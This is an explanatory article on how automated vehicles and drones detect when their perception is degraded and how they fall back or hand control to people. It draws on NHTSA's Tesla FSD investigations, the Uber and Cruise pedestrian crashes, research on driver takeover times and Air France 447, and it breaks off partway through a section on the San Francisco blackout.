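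Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) can follow a route but is a Level 2 system, so the driver must supervise it. In mid-2021 Tesla began to drop radar and rely only on cameras, an approach it calls Tesla Vision. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the company then developed a degradation detection system, meant to detect when the cameras have poor visibility and alert the driver. Tesla sent it to new and existing cars as a software update.

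Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has argued that radar makes the car less safe. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) quotes private messages in which Musk wrote that vision had become so good that "radar actually reduces signal/noise". If cameras are nearly always right, a second sensor with many false echoes will mostly cause mistakes. Musk conceded that vision with high-resolution radar would be better than vision alone, but said no such radar existed. Electrek's editor replied that it did, and reports that Tesla engineers had tried to talk Musk out of removing radar.

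Musk's argument is about using radar to decide when to brake. A noisy radar could still help monitor the cameras. One false echo from a bridge is a poor reason to brake hard, but cameras missing half of the radar's moving targets for several minutes is a good reason to warn the driver. With cameras alone, the software has to rely mostly on their own images to tell whether they are blinded.

Tesla also relies on the driver. Fortune (2024) reported that the company has repeatedly said that FSD cannot drive itself and that drivers must be ready to intervene at all times. Relying on the driver works best for dangers the driver can see. A person can see fog, but may not know how much it impairs the car's cameras.

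### Nine crashes in reduced visibility

NHTSA opened investigation PE24031 on 17 October 2024. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes in which a Tesla using FSD entered sun glare, fog, airborne dust or similar conditions. In one crash, the car struck and killed a pedestrian, and another crash injured someone.

Weeks later, NHTSA asked Tesla for mileage, crash and alert data in *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024). The letter raised the possibility that drivers did not know they were responsible for choosing the operational design domain (ODD). Level 2 leaves that choice to drivers, so one who switches FSD on in fog has in effect decided that the system can cope with it.

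The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023, and Tesla reported it to NHTSA on 27 June 2024. The next day Tesla began work on an update to the degradation detection system. By March 2026 NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it.

On 18 March 2026 the agency closed PE24031 and moved the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers about 3.2 million vehicles. By then it had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes it reviewed, the system either failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until just before impact. The agency had learned of some of the crashes from Tesla's answers, and in each of those FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

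A check for vanishing objects might have helped where FSD lost a vehicle it was already tracking. In cases where FSD never detected the vehicle, the car needed some other evidence that its view was poor.

Tesla told NHTSA that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it at the time. By Tesla's analysis, the update would probably have made no difference in the other six, and an earlier alert might not have prevented even those three. A second notice from the same day, also titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), extends the agency's concern to the updated system and adds six more recent incidents for review.

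On an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla also announced a different fix, "direct photon-counting", which it said eliminates the degradation that glare causes. Better use of the camera's raw signal could plausibly recover detail near a bright sun. Fog and dust are harder to correct for, because they scatter or block light before it reaches the lens.

### What the regulator asked Tesla to measure

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of 2 July with 24 numbered requests, breaks the performance of a degradation monitor into separate intervals. For each condition in which FSD hands control back, Tesla must state the time:

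- from when the obscurity first comes into view until the system recognises it
- from recognition until the system decides to stay on or disengage
- from recognition until it alerts the driver
- from the alert until it disengages

Suppose a car at 100 km/h encounters sudden glare, takes three seconds to recognise it and another second to sound an alert. The car travels 111 metres in that time, so it would hit a lorry stopped 100 metres ahead before the driver heard the alert. Even after an alert, the driver needs more time to take over. Reporting only that the system "detected glare" would hide the fact that the alert came too late.

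Another question in the letter is which reduced-visibility conditions the system cannot recognise. Tesla cannot answer that from the monitor's alerts, because an unrecognised condition produces none. It would have to compare recorded drives with an independent reference, such as radar data from a test car or labels that people add to the video.

In another request, NHTSA asks how far away FSD can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, and how accurately it measures their relative speed. An engineer could use those distances to work out a safe speed for each condition, as UN Regulation No. 157 requires for automated lane-keeping. NHTSA also asks for the fog density or visibility range that each figure applies to, which avoids treating all fog as one context.

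Parts of Tesla's monitor appear to be trained classifiers. The letter asks about two versions, the "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and the "Vision Failsafe Ranker", including how much data each was trained on, how many examples had fog, glare or dust, and what cut-off triggers a response. If few of the training examples had dust, the monitor may fail in dust for the same reason as the detector it is supposed to check.

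NHTSA also wants an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", along with the tests and messages behind it. The agency believes the document is relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of using cameras alone. Its contents are not public, so the title is weak evidence of what Tesla's engineers concluded.

Tesla had until 12 August to reply. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline for eight of the answers to 23 September, including those on the radar document and on false alarms. The answers about recognition times and detection distances were still due in August. By early December 2026, NHTSA had apparently neither closed the case nor announced a recall. According to Electrek, an engineering analysis usually takes up to 18 months, so this one could run until September 2027. E&E News' *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla’s ‘full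 self-driving’ mode* reports that if NHTSA finds a safety defect and Tesla does not issue a recall, a panel would consider whether to force one.

### Missed degradation and needless braking

A monitor that reacts to weaker signs of degradation can catch more of it, but will also raise more false alerts. Suppose a fleet drives for a million minutes, 1,000 of them in dangerous glare or fog. A sensitive setting catches 950 of those minutes but raises 20,000 false alerts, about 21 for each correct one, so drivers may learn to ignore it. A less sensitive setting raises only 1,000 false alerts but misses 300 of the dangerous minutes.

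In 2024 Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA has asked Tesla why it did this and has requested any study of how the change affected drivers' ability to respond. It has also asked how Tesla reduced needless braking in poor visibility, and whether doing so caused the system to miss more real hazards.

In a separate case, NHTSA had spent four years investigating needless braking. Its *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) covers 695,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars from 2021 and 2022. Drivers typically reported losing 10 to 20 mph (16 to 32 km/h) within one to three seconds at highway speed, with nothing ahead in their lane. Many said the braking happened in sunshine, with shadows on the road. After removing duplicates, NHTSA counted about 25,900 incidents and no crashes.

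On 29 June 2026, NHTSA closed its investigation of unexpected braking in Tesla vehicles, citing a "low demonstrated hazard to drivers", but it did not find that the cars were free of defects. It announced the decision on 2 July, the date of its letter about FSD in poor visibility. Tesla had released software changes in early 2022. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) gives 45 reports for 2024, 19 for 2025 and three for the first half of 2026.

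NHTSA found that some of Tesla's data on unexpected braking correlated with the move from radar and cameras to cameras alone, which counts against Musk's claim that radar was the noisy part. Shadows do not reflect radar, so radar could have helped the car avoid mistaking them for obstacles. But reports later fell to almost nothing in cars without radar, which suggests that software can remove many false alarms from a camera system. Publicity also affected how many people complained, so the counts are only a rough measure of the fault.

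With 25,900 incidents and no crashes on one side and nine crashes on the other, Tesla should accept far more false alarms when they cause only brief slowing that a driver can override with the accelerator, as most drivers in those incidents did. Stopping is more dangerous. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two deaths involving Teslas that were stationary in live lanes with driver assistance engaged. In one, another vehicle hit a stopped Model 3 from behind on a Mesa freeway, according to *A second Tesla driver died stopped on a freeway with Autopilot/Self-Driving on* (Lambert, 2026). Tesla redacted the reasons from the public records, so nobody outside the company can tell whether a perception error stopped the cars.

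### What crash reports leave out

The nine crashes show that the monitor can fail in ordinary glare and fog, but not how often it does. If FSD had driven 10 million miles in such conditions, nine crashes would mean one every 1.1 million miles. Over a billion miles, it would be one every 111 million. The July letter requests monthly mileage by driving mode, including manual driving, but not by visibility. Total mileage isn't enough to work out how often the monitor fails in these conditions, because drivers may switch FSD off in fog, or switch it on because they can't see well themselves.

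Crash reports also overrepresent the cases in which the monitor failed. Suppose cars meet dangerous glare 100,000 times and the monitor catches 99% of it. If one in 100 of the missed cases ends in a crash but only one in 100,000 of the caught ones does, there will be about ten crashes after a miss and one after a timely alert. An investigator who reads only the crash reports will find that the monitor failed in about ten of the eleven crashes.

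The count of crashes is uncertain too. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying all relevant crashes consistently, and the agency believes some may be missing. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) is part of a separate audit of crash reports that Tesla filed months late. NHTSA also counts only crashes in conditions that the car cannot clear for itself. It notes that wipers may clear ordinary rain and headlights may overcome darkness, so a crash on a wet night may not count.

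The Smart Summon investigation had better data on use. NHTSA knew that 159 incidents had occurred in millions of sessions, and it closed the case partly because they were so rare. But its published summary does not give the number of sessions that began with snow on the cameras, so we can't tell from two crashes how common that failure is.

Tesla could estimate its monitor's miss rate by drawing recorded drives at random, asking people to label the visibility, and comparing their labels with the monitor's alerts. NHTSA has asked for similar counts of correct alerts, false alerts and misses on Tesla's own datasets. However, a dataset with a lot of fog would not show how often the monitor is wrong on ordinary roads.

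Outsiders may never see the answers a company gives regulators. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024) asked NHTSA to keep the company's account of FSD in reduced visibility secret permanently, arguing that competitors could use it. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) states that a later set of replies has no public version. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, November 2026) identified further deaths from federal records that were again partly redacted.

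## What the system does after losing authority

A car is still moving when a monitor detects that it can no longer perceive its surroundings well enough to drive. At 100 km/h it covers 28 metres every second, and something has to control it until it stops. Gating relies on a less dangerous action being available at that point. A delivery robot at the kerb can wait, but a car on a motorway has only imperfect options and must choose among them using the same impaired sensors.

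### Why stopping can be dangerous

A minimal risk condition is the stable stop that an automated vehicle makes to reduce the risk of a crash when it cannot continue its trip. A minimal risk manoeuvre is the driving that brings it to that stop, such as braking and pulling onto the hard shoulder. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, notes that "minimal risk" is at best a relative term. A car stopped in the fast lane at night may be in less danger than if it had kept driving blind, but it is still in a lot of danger. Engineers therefore distinguish a minimal risk condition from a safe state, in which the remaining risk is acceptable.

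Suppose a car at 50 km/h loses its front camera and brakes as hard as it can, at 8 m/s². A driver one second behind takes 1.5 seconds to react. Even if that driver brakes equally hard, the gap is about 7 metres too short and the cars collide. Braking gently, at 2 m/s², gives the driver behind plenty of room, but the first car travels 48 metres instead of 12 without seeing what is ahead.

*Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* follows earlier work in which some of the same researchers simulated a similar case. In the simulation, a remotely driven car loses its connection on a city street and brakes in a straight line. They concluded that this fallback can be unsafe when another vehicle is behind. They considered a stop to be a minimal risk manoeuvre only if the vehicle takes its surroundings into account. That requires perception, which the car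 may have just lost.

### Matching the fallback to what still works

A car with one dirty camera can do more than a car whose main computer has failed. Gyllenhammar, Brännström and colleagues (2021), in *Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems*, argued for a hierarchy of minimal risk conditions to cope with this variety. General Motors' robotaxi company Cruise used a hierarchy of this kind. A regulatory filing by Cruise (2024) includes its five "degraded states", ranked by how much driving ability remains:

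| State | What has gone wrong | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A harmless fault | Carries on until the end of the shift |
| 2 | A tolerable fault in a safety system | Finishes the trip, under tighter limits if necessary, and returns to base |
| 3 | A fault that puts its ability to drive at risk | Pulls over at the side of the road |
| 4 | Partial loss of the main driving system | Slows gradually on the backup system and steers clear of places such as junctions |
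| 5 | Total loss of the main driving system | Brakes quickly to a stop in its lane |

On a motorway, a designer might add a step between states 2 and 3, in which the car slows down and leaves at the next exit. If the exit is 2 kilometres away, the car needs usable sensors for two minutes at 60 km/h. Pulling over might take ten seconds and requires a view of the shoulder, while stopping in lane requires little more than working brakes. Cars with more severe failures therefore tend to stop in more dangerous places. A car that begins to slow down or head for an exit at the first sign of trouble is more likely to reach a safer place to stop.

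Cruise's states responded to malfunctions, but a working camera can still produce poor images when it faces a low sun. A hierarchy like this therefore also needs limits tied to measured sensing quality.

The risk depends only partly on where the car stops. Kröger and Brettin (2026) report in *Automated vehicles* that Gyllenhammar and colleagues would judge a minimal risk condition by how often cars resort to it, how dangerous the position is and how quickly someone resolves it. If a minute in a live lane is 100 times as dangerous as a minute on the shoulder, a one-minute stop in the lane is less risky than a three-hour wait on the shoulder.

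Kröger and Brettin collected nearly 30 reasons for a minimal risk manoeuvre, from flash ice to passengers interfering with the controls. In brainstorming sessions with up to eight participants, they considered what might happen after five of these. In most scenarios the car could stop as planned, but in some it would have kept driving in breach of traffic rules or its own design limits. The scenarios are based on expert judgement rather than crash data, but they show how a stop can lead to another hard choice. For example, a remote operator who tries to move a damaged car from a motorway lane to the shoulder may lose the connection halfway, or the car may swerve into a faster lane.

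One solution is to limit, before the trip, where the car may operate. Kröger and Brettin suggest that a car should perhaps not drive itself where its emergency stop would leave it in an unacceptable position, even if it can handle the road. That might rule out a long bridge with no shoulder. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* applies the same principle to remote driving, and proposes permitting it only where a dedicated onboard system could bring the car to a safe stop. Otherwise, if the connection drops while an operator is steering a car through roadworks that its own software cannot handle, neither the operator nor that software can stop it safely. These rules help ensure that the car has a less dangerous action available, but they also prevent it from operating on some roads where it would rarely have needed that action.

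### The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 45 mph (72 km/h) with a safety operator on board. NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed what the software had made of her:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
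|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, as she was not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
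| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The software predicted movement partly from an object's earlier positions, but it discarded them whenever it reclassified the object. Herzberg was walking steadily across the road, but the software treated her as a new object after each change. It predicted that unknown objects would stay still and that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

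The sensors had detected her early enough for the car to stop. At 3.9 seconds before impact the car was 74 metres away, and steady braking at 3 m/s² would have stopped it in about 67 metres. The software did not need to identify her before slowing the car. It had repeatedly changed its classification of an object next to the car's lane, which was itself evidence of poor perception and could have triggered a lower speed.

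When the software recognised an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it began a one-second delay that Uber called action suppression. The delay applied whenever avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 m/s² or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. During that second the software did not brake or alert the operator. It checked the hazard and looked for another path, unless the operator took over first. If braking within those limits could still prevent the collision after the delay, the car would brake as hard as they allowed. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe.

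The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h). Braking at 7 m/s² from the moment the software recognised the emergency would have cut the impact speed to roughly 30 km/h, if the brakes had reached that deceleration instantly. If deceleration had built up at no more than 5 m/s³, the car would still have hit her at about 56 km/h. By then the delay was only part of the problem, and slowing earlier would have helped far more.

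Uber told the NTSB that it had introduced the delay because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently. The worry was reasonable, since in the previous 18 months its test cars had been in 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle ran into the back of the test car. But the rule in effect treated driving on as the safe fallback, because it required extra confirmation before braking hard but not before continuing at 70 km/h towards something the software could not identify.

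Uber relied on the operator to intervene, but she was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up only about a second before impact. The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking could have helped, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements, assuming its sensors worked perfectly. The braking system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed below 10 mph (16 km/h) in the other three.

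After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its classification changes, and to brake as hard as permitted even when braking can only make a crash less severe. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told the NTSB that the new software would have started controlled braking more than four seconds before the original impact.

### The 2023 Cruise crash in San Francisco

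In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi stopped after hitting a pedestrian, but its fallback then made it move again. A human driver in a Nissan had hit the pedestrian first and thrown her into the robotaxi's path in the next lane. The robotaxi struck her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h), ran over her and stopped 1.78 seconds after first contact. Less than a tenth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over. It dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h) and came to its final stop 8.8 seconds after first contact.

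Cruise commissioned the engineering firm Exponent to find out why, and included the firm's analysis in its filing. The software was meant to respond to a collision according to its severity, which it estimated partly from where the impact occurred. It located the impact using the tracks of nearby objects from just before the collision. The pedestrian was lying so close to the front of the car that the lidar could detect only her raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The software therefore classified the collision as a side impact. It was designed to stop in the outermost lane after this kind of side impact, whereas a frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop.

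The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane, so it need not have moved even with the wrong diagnosis. But its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, and the software determined that it still had to pull over. Her feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and did not classify or track them.

A much simpler signal ended the manoeuvre. The pedestrian's body resisted the car's motion, so one rear wheel turned out of step with the others. At 5.8 seconds the mismatch put the car into a degraded state, and it stopped. Koopman notes that it might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet (30 metres). Exponent found no faulty hardware or software that could have contributed. The system worked as designed, but it had the pedestrian's location wrong.

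Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and investigated before driving on. Koopman draws a stricter rule from the case. He argues that after a collision, a car should not move until it is clear where every vulnerable road user is, including anyone under the car. Remote staff connected to the car within about five seconds, but it was already pulling over. Koopman argues that the car should have waited briefly for them.

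Cruise had a reason to favour moving. San Francisco officials had complained for months about its stranded cars blocking streets and emergency vehicles, and a fleet that always stops can jam a city, as Waymo's did during a power cut. But blocking a lane for a minute does little harm compared with even a small chance of driving over an injured person. After a collision, a car should stay put by default and pull over only if it has positive evidence that the space under and around it is clear. In Tempe the safer action was to brake, but the Cruise car had already braked and needed to remain still. A designer therefore can't choose one fallback for every situation, and a car that chooses among several can choose wrongly when it perceives badly.

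### Holding the last command or updating it cautiously

Some systems cannot stop. A drone following a vehicle needs a heading at every moment, so a gate that rejects the latest estimate must supply a replacement. The choice of replacement can matter as much as the gate. In the simulation by Gaus and colleagues, collisions increased when the fallback was changed from a safe wait to driving straight ahead.

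Ahmari, Hemmati and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence-Gated Vision-Only Heading Alignment for UAV–UGV Cooperative Systems*, compared two options for a drone that aligns itself with a ground vehicle by camera. Their gate accepts a predicted heading only if the vehicle fills at least 2.6% of the image and recent predictions vary by no more than 0.26 degrees, measured as a standard deviation. When the gate rejects a prediction, the simplest policy is to repeat the last command. The alternative is to move part of the way towards the new prediction:

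new command = (1 − α) × last command + α × prediction,

where α is between 0 and 1. After a long run of rejections the rule switches to a different blending factor, so that the command does not fall too far behind.

Suppose the last command was 10 degrees, the prediction from the camera is now 14, and α is 0.2. If the prediction stays the same, the cautious rule issues 10.8 degrees, then 11.4, and reaches 12.7 after five steps. The first policy would still be issuing 10, which is out of date if the ground vehicle has turned. If the prediction was a momentary error, the cautious rule has moved the command only a fifth of the way toward it.

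The researchers replayed recordings from an indoor laboratory, where a motion-capture system supplied the true heading, and added random noise to the vehicle's measured position or size in the image. The table shows the results without noise and at the highest noise levels. Jerkiness is the average change in the command's rate of change from one step to the next. Lower values mean smoother commands.

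| Condition | Policy | Predictions accepted | Average error of commands | Jerkiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added noise | Use every prediction | 100% | 0.094° | 0.018 |
| | Gate, hold last command | 96% | 0.102° | 0.026 |
| | Gate, cautious update | 96% | 0.100° | 0.022 |
| Noisy position | Use every prediction | 100% | 0.748° | 1.813 |
| | Gate, hold last command | 1.6% | 3.215° | 0.081 |
| | Gate, cautious update | 1.6% | 0.496° | 0.124 |
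| Noisy size | Use every prediction | 100% | 0.228° | 0.482 |
| | Gate, hold last command | 54% | 0.350° | 0.201 |
| | Gate, cautious update | 54% | 0.248° | 0.192 |

With a noisy position, the gate accepted only a few predictions, and their average error was 0.44 degrees, compared with 0.75 for all predictions. But holding the last command between accepted predictions produced an error of more than 3 degrees, over four times the error without a gate. The commands were very smooth because they hardly changed. The cautious update cut the error by about 85%, and its commands were still far smoother than those produced by using every prediction.

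Those results favour the cautious update over holding, but they are weaker evidence that the gate helps. Using every prediction was slightly more accurate than either gated policy both when no noise was added and when the size was noisy. When the position was noisy, the cautious rule was blending on more than 98% of steps, so it was little more than a smoothing filter. Smoothing every prediction without a gate might have worked about as well, because random noise that differs at every step largely averages out, but the comparison did not include that option.

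Blending would also help much less if the camera were wrong in the same direction for several seconds. If the camera locked onto the wrong vehicle, the cautious rule would turn the drone slowly towards that vehicle. The commands also did not steer a real drone in these tests, so an error could not change what the camera saw next. Ahmari and colleagues list longer closed-loop tests as future work.

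A car that holds its last command keeps its speed as well as its direction. Uber's car did something close to this during the one-second delay, when it kept going without emergency braking. Holding the last command is safest when that command is to wait, as it is for a robot standing at the kerb.

### Switching back and forth near a threshold

A gate with a single threshold can also grant and withdraw authority repeatedly. If a robot may act when its confidence score is at least 0.70, and the score hovers around that value, small random changes will keep moving the score across the threshold. A car in this position might brake, accelerate and brake again, which is uncomfortable for passengers and dangerous for the driver behind.

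This drawback may appear in the drone results. Without added noise, the gate that held the last command rejected fewer than 4% of predictions, yet the commands were 38% jerkier than with no gate. Each time the gate started accepting predictions again, the command could jump from an old value to a new one.

The usual remedy is hysteresis, which means using separate thresholds for losing and regaining authority. In this trace, the robot with two thresholds loses authority when its score falls below 0.70 and regains it only at 0.80 or above:

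| Reading | Score | One threshold (0.70) | Two thresholds (0.70 and 0.80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 | Act | Act |
| 2 | 0.69 | Wait | Wait |
| 3 | 0.72 | Act | Wait |
| 4 | 0.68 | Wait | Wait |
| 5 | 0.71 | Act | Wait |
| 6 | 0.66 | Wait | Wait |
| 7 | 0.73 | Act | Wait |
| 8 | 0.78 | Act | Wait |
| 9 | 0.81 | Act | Act |
| 10 | 0.79 | Act | Act |

The robot switches modes six times with the single threshold and only twice with the pair. With the pair, it waits at a score of 0.78 but later acts at 0.79, because by then it has regained authority. Coverage is lower, since the robot acts on three readings instead of seven.

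A designer could recover some coverage by setting the thresholds on either side of 0.70, at 0.65 and 0.75. In this trace the robot would never lose authority, but it would act on scores as low as 0.66. If 0.70 is the lowest score at which the error rate is acceptable, neither threshold can be below it.

The gap between the two thresholds also has to be wide compared with the noise in the score. Suppose the underlying score is exactly 0.70 and each reading varies around it independently, with a standard deviation of 0.03. At ten readings a second, a robot with a single threshold at 0.70 gains or loses authority about five times a second. If it must reach a second threshold of 0.80 to regain authority, it does so by chance only about once every four minutes. Real errors often persist from one reading to the next, so a designer may also require the score to stay high for several seconds before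 the robot regains authority.

That waiting period should apply only when the car is regaining full authority. If the car also waited several seconds before giving up authority, it would keep driving on poor perception during that time. Uber's delay had this flaw because it postponed the protective action. At 43 mph (69 km/h), the car moved 19 metres closer to Herzberg with a second's delay.

Rules for driverless cars make regaining authority harder still after a full stop. Under EU rules, a fully automated vehicle may leave a minimal risk condition only once its own checks or an operator confirm that the cause is gone. Kröger and Brettin report that the standard ISO 23793-1 always requires a person to be involved. They add that even a car whose sensors have recovered may be safer staying on a motorway's hard shoulder than pulling out into fast traffic. A score high enough for continuing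 at 100 km/h may therefore be too low for starting again from a standstill.

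## Passing decisions to people

Many systems that lose the authority to act hand the decision to a person. A Level 3 car asks its driver to take over, and a robotaxi may ask remote staff whether to proceed. The person can improve on the machine's decision only if they have enough time to respond, understand what is happening, and don't already have other requests waiting.

### How quickly drivers take over

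Most of the evidence on drivers comes from simulators. Typically, a participant reads or watches a video while the simulated car drives itself, until an alarm warns that something is blocking the lane. Researchers then time how long the participant takes to brake, steer or press a button. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 520 average times from 129 studies. The overall average was 2.72 seconds, but the averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The slowest group had a 60-second countdown, so its members may have felt no need to hurry.

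Using a handheld device added 1.33 seconds on average to the time drivers took to take over from an automated car. A car at 100 km/h travels 37 metres in that extra time. A visual task that left the hands free added only 0.29 seconds. Participants were one second faster the second time they took over in an experiment, so ordinary drivers, who may go months between handovers, could be slower than these averages suggest.

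A carmaker that plans for the average driver will give slower drivers too little time. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and found that takeover times typically have a long tail of slow responses. In one experiment they cite, young drivers who had been reading took 3.61 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.79. If those times follow a log-normal distribution, a common shape for skewed data, about 5% of such drivers need more than 7 seconds. Researchers often test handovers with a 7-second time budget, which would run out before one driver in 20 had begun to brake or steer. (That experiment was not urgent, and Zhang and colleagues found that people respond faster when a collision is close.)

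Liang and colleagues propose setting the time budget to a driver's predicted takeover time plus a buffer for the manoeuvre. In ten studies that recommended a budget, the takeover time averaged 2.65 seconds and the buffer averaged 6 seconds. A car at 120 km/h covers 288 metres in the combined 8.65 seconds, more than twice the forward detection range that UN Regulation No. 157 requires at that speed. A car that first detects an obstacle at the edge of that range therefore has to brake without waiting for the driver. Handing over works better for limits that the car can predict, such as the end of a motorway.

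Asking drivers to take over much earlier is not always better. Liang and colleagues cite evidence that drivers can mistake a very early request for a false alarm, which is dangerous if they then ignore it.

### How well drivers do after taking over

People who respond quickly to a takeover request can still respond badly. *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time*, which covers 51 studies, found that faster takeovers were associated with stronger acceleration forces, less steady lane-keeping and moderately more crashes. Urgency might explain this, since a driver about to hit something must act fast and has little room, but the evidence on urgency conflicts. In the same review, takeover times were about 37% longer when requests were urgent, whereas Zhang and colleagues found they were shorter.

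*A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Takeover Performance During Conditionally Automated Driving* (Weaver and DeLucia, 2020) combined 51 experiments on how well drivers take back control from an automated car. Drivers did worse when they were busy with another activity, especially one that competed with driving for the same mental and physical resources. There was only weak evidence that they also did worse with less time to take over. Giving drivers extra information during the takeover made no measurable difference, so a better dashboard display may not be enough to help a distracted driver understand the situation.

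The type of hazard may affect a takeover more than what the driver was doing beforehand. In a simulator study, *When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, 2026), drivers took over for either a pedestrian or a crash blocking the road, after having no other task, holding a conversation or doing a memory exercise. The type of hazard affected their driving more than the task did. Pedestrians led to longer and more variable manoeuvres, perhaps because a driver has to guess where a pedestrian will go next. A camera that watches the driver's eyes cannot measure how hard the takeover will be, and a car that hands over because it cannot identify what is ahead may be unable to estimate this either.

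Danger can keep growing while a driver takes over from an automated system. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers on real roads by 364 drivers of cars with Level 2 systems. In 2,031 of the takeovers they analysed, the car was still closing on a vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. In 78.5% of these cases, the minimum time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) was lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its minimum about 1.2 seconds after disengagement.

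These figures do not show that people drove worse than the system would have. If a car is 40 metres behind a lorry and closing at 10 m/s, the time to collision is four seconds, and it falls to three a second later unless someone brakes. Many of the drivers were also alert. In 65.6% of takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver began to brake or steer before the system disengaged. A driver who looks up from a phone when an alarm sounds responds later. In some of the Tesla crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the warning came just before impact, which left almost no time to respond.

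### Air France Flight 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed, killing all 228 people on board. The pilots had taken control within seconds of a handover, with more than 10 kilometres of height in which to recover. The account below follows the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, the French air accident investigation agency.

Ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The speed on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60 (510 to 110 km/h), although the aircraft had not slowed down. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the flight computers rejected the unreliable data, disconnected the autopilot and automatic thrust, and switched to a control mode with fewer protections. The new mode could warn the pilots of a stall, in which the wings lose lift, but it no longer stopped them from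 raising the nose far enough to cause one.

| Time after the autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The co-pilot on the right takes the controls and soon raises the nose |
| 11 seconds | The other co-pilot says they have lost the speeds |
| 31 seconds | The left-hand speed display is correct again |
| 46 seconds | The stall warning begins to sound continuously |
| About 1 minute | All three speed displays agree |
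| About 1 minute 37 seconds | The captain returns from a rest break, and the stall warning soon stops |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The aircraft hits the sea |

The sensor fault lasted only about a minute. In that time the co-pilot's inputs made the aircraft climb from 35,000 feet towards 38,000, and it lost a lot of speed. Both co-pilots had practised flying with unreliable airspeed in a simulator within the previous six months. They noticed the speeds were wrong but did not connect this with the procedure they had practised, and they never recognised the stall.

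The stall warning misled the pilots further because it depended on valid speed readings. It stopped after 54 seconds, when the stall was so deep that the computers rejected the readings again. When the co-pilot later correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning returned. Silence could mean either that the aircraft was flying normally or that the system could no longer detect a stall, the same ambiguity as in a detector's empty list.

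The computers correctly stopped using the airspeed readings, but they handed over the aircraft all at once, at night and in turbulence, to a crew who then had to diagnose the fault while flying by hand. Just before the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft was flying level with its nose about 2.5 degrees up. Holding roughly that angle and the same thrust would probably have kept it flying safely until the readings returned. An autopilot could in principle do this for a minute, using the sensors that still work, while the crew find the fault.

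Unlike MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX, the automation on Air France Flight 447 correctly handed control to the pilots when it lost reliable airspeed readings, but the pilots did not understand the situation. Other A330 and A340 crews had temporarily lost airspeed readings in cruise without crashing, so this kind of handover often works.

### The San Francisco blackout

Remote staff can understand a request and still answer too late because hundreds of other requests are waiting. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But a car sometimes asks remote staff to confirm that it may cross, then waits for the answer.

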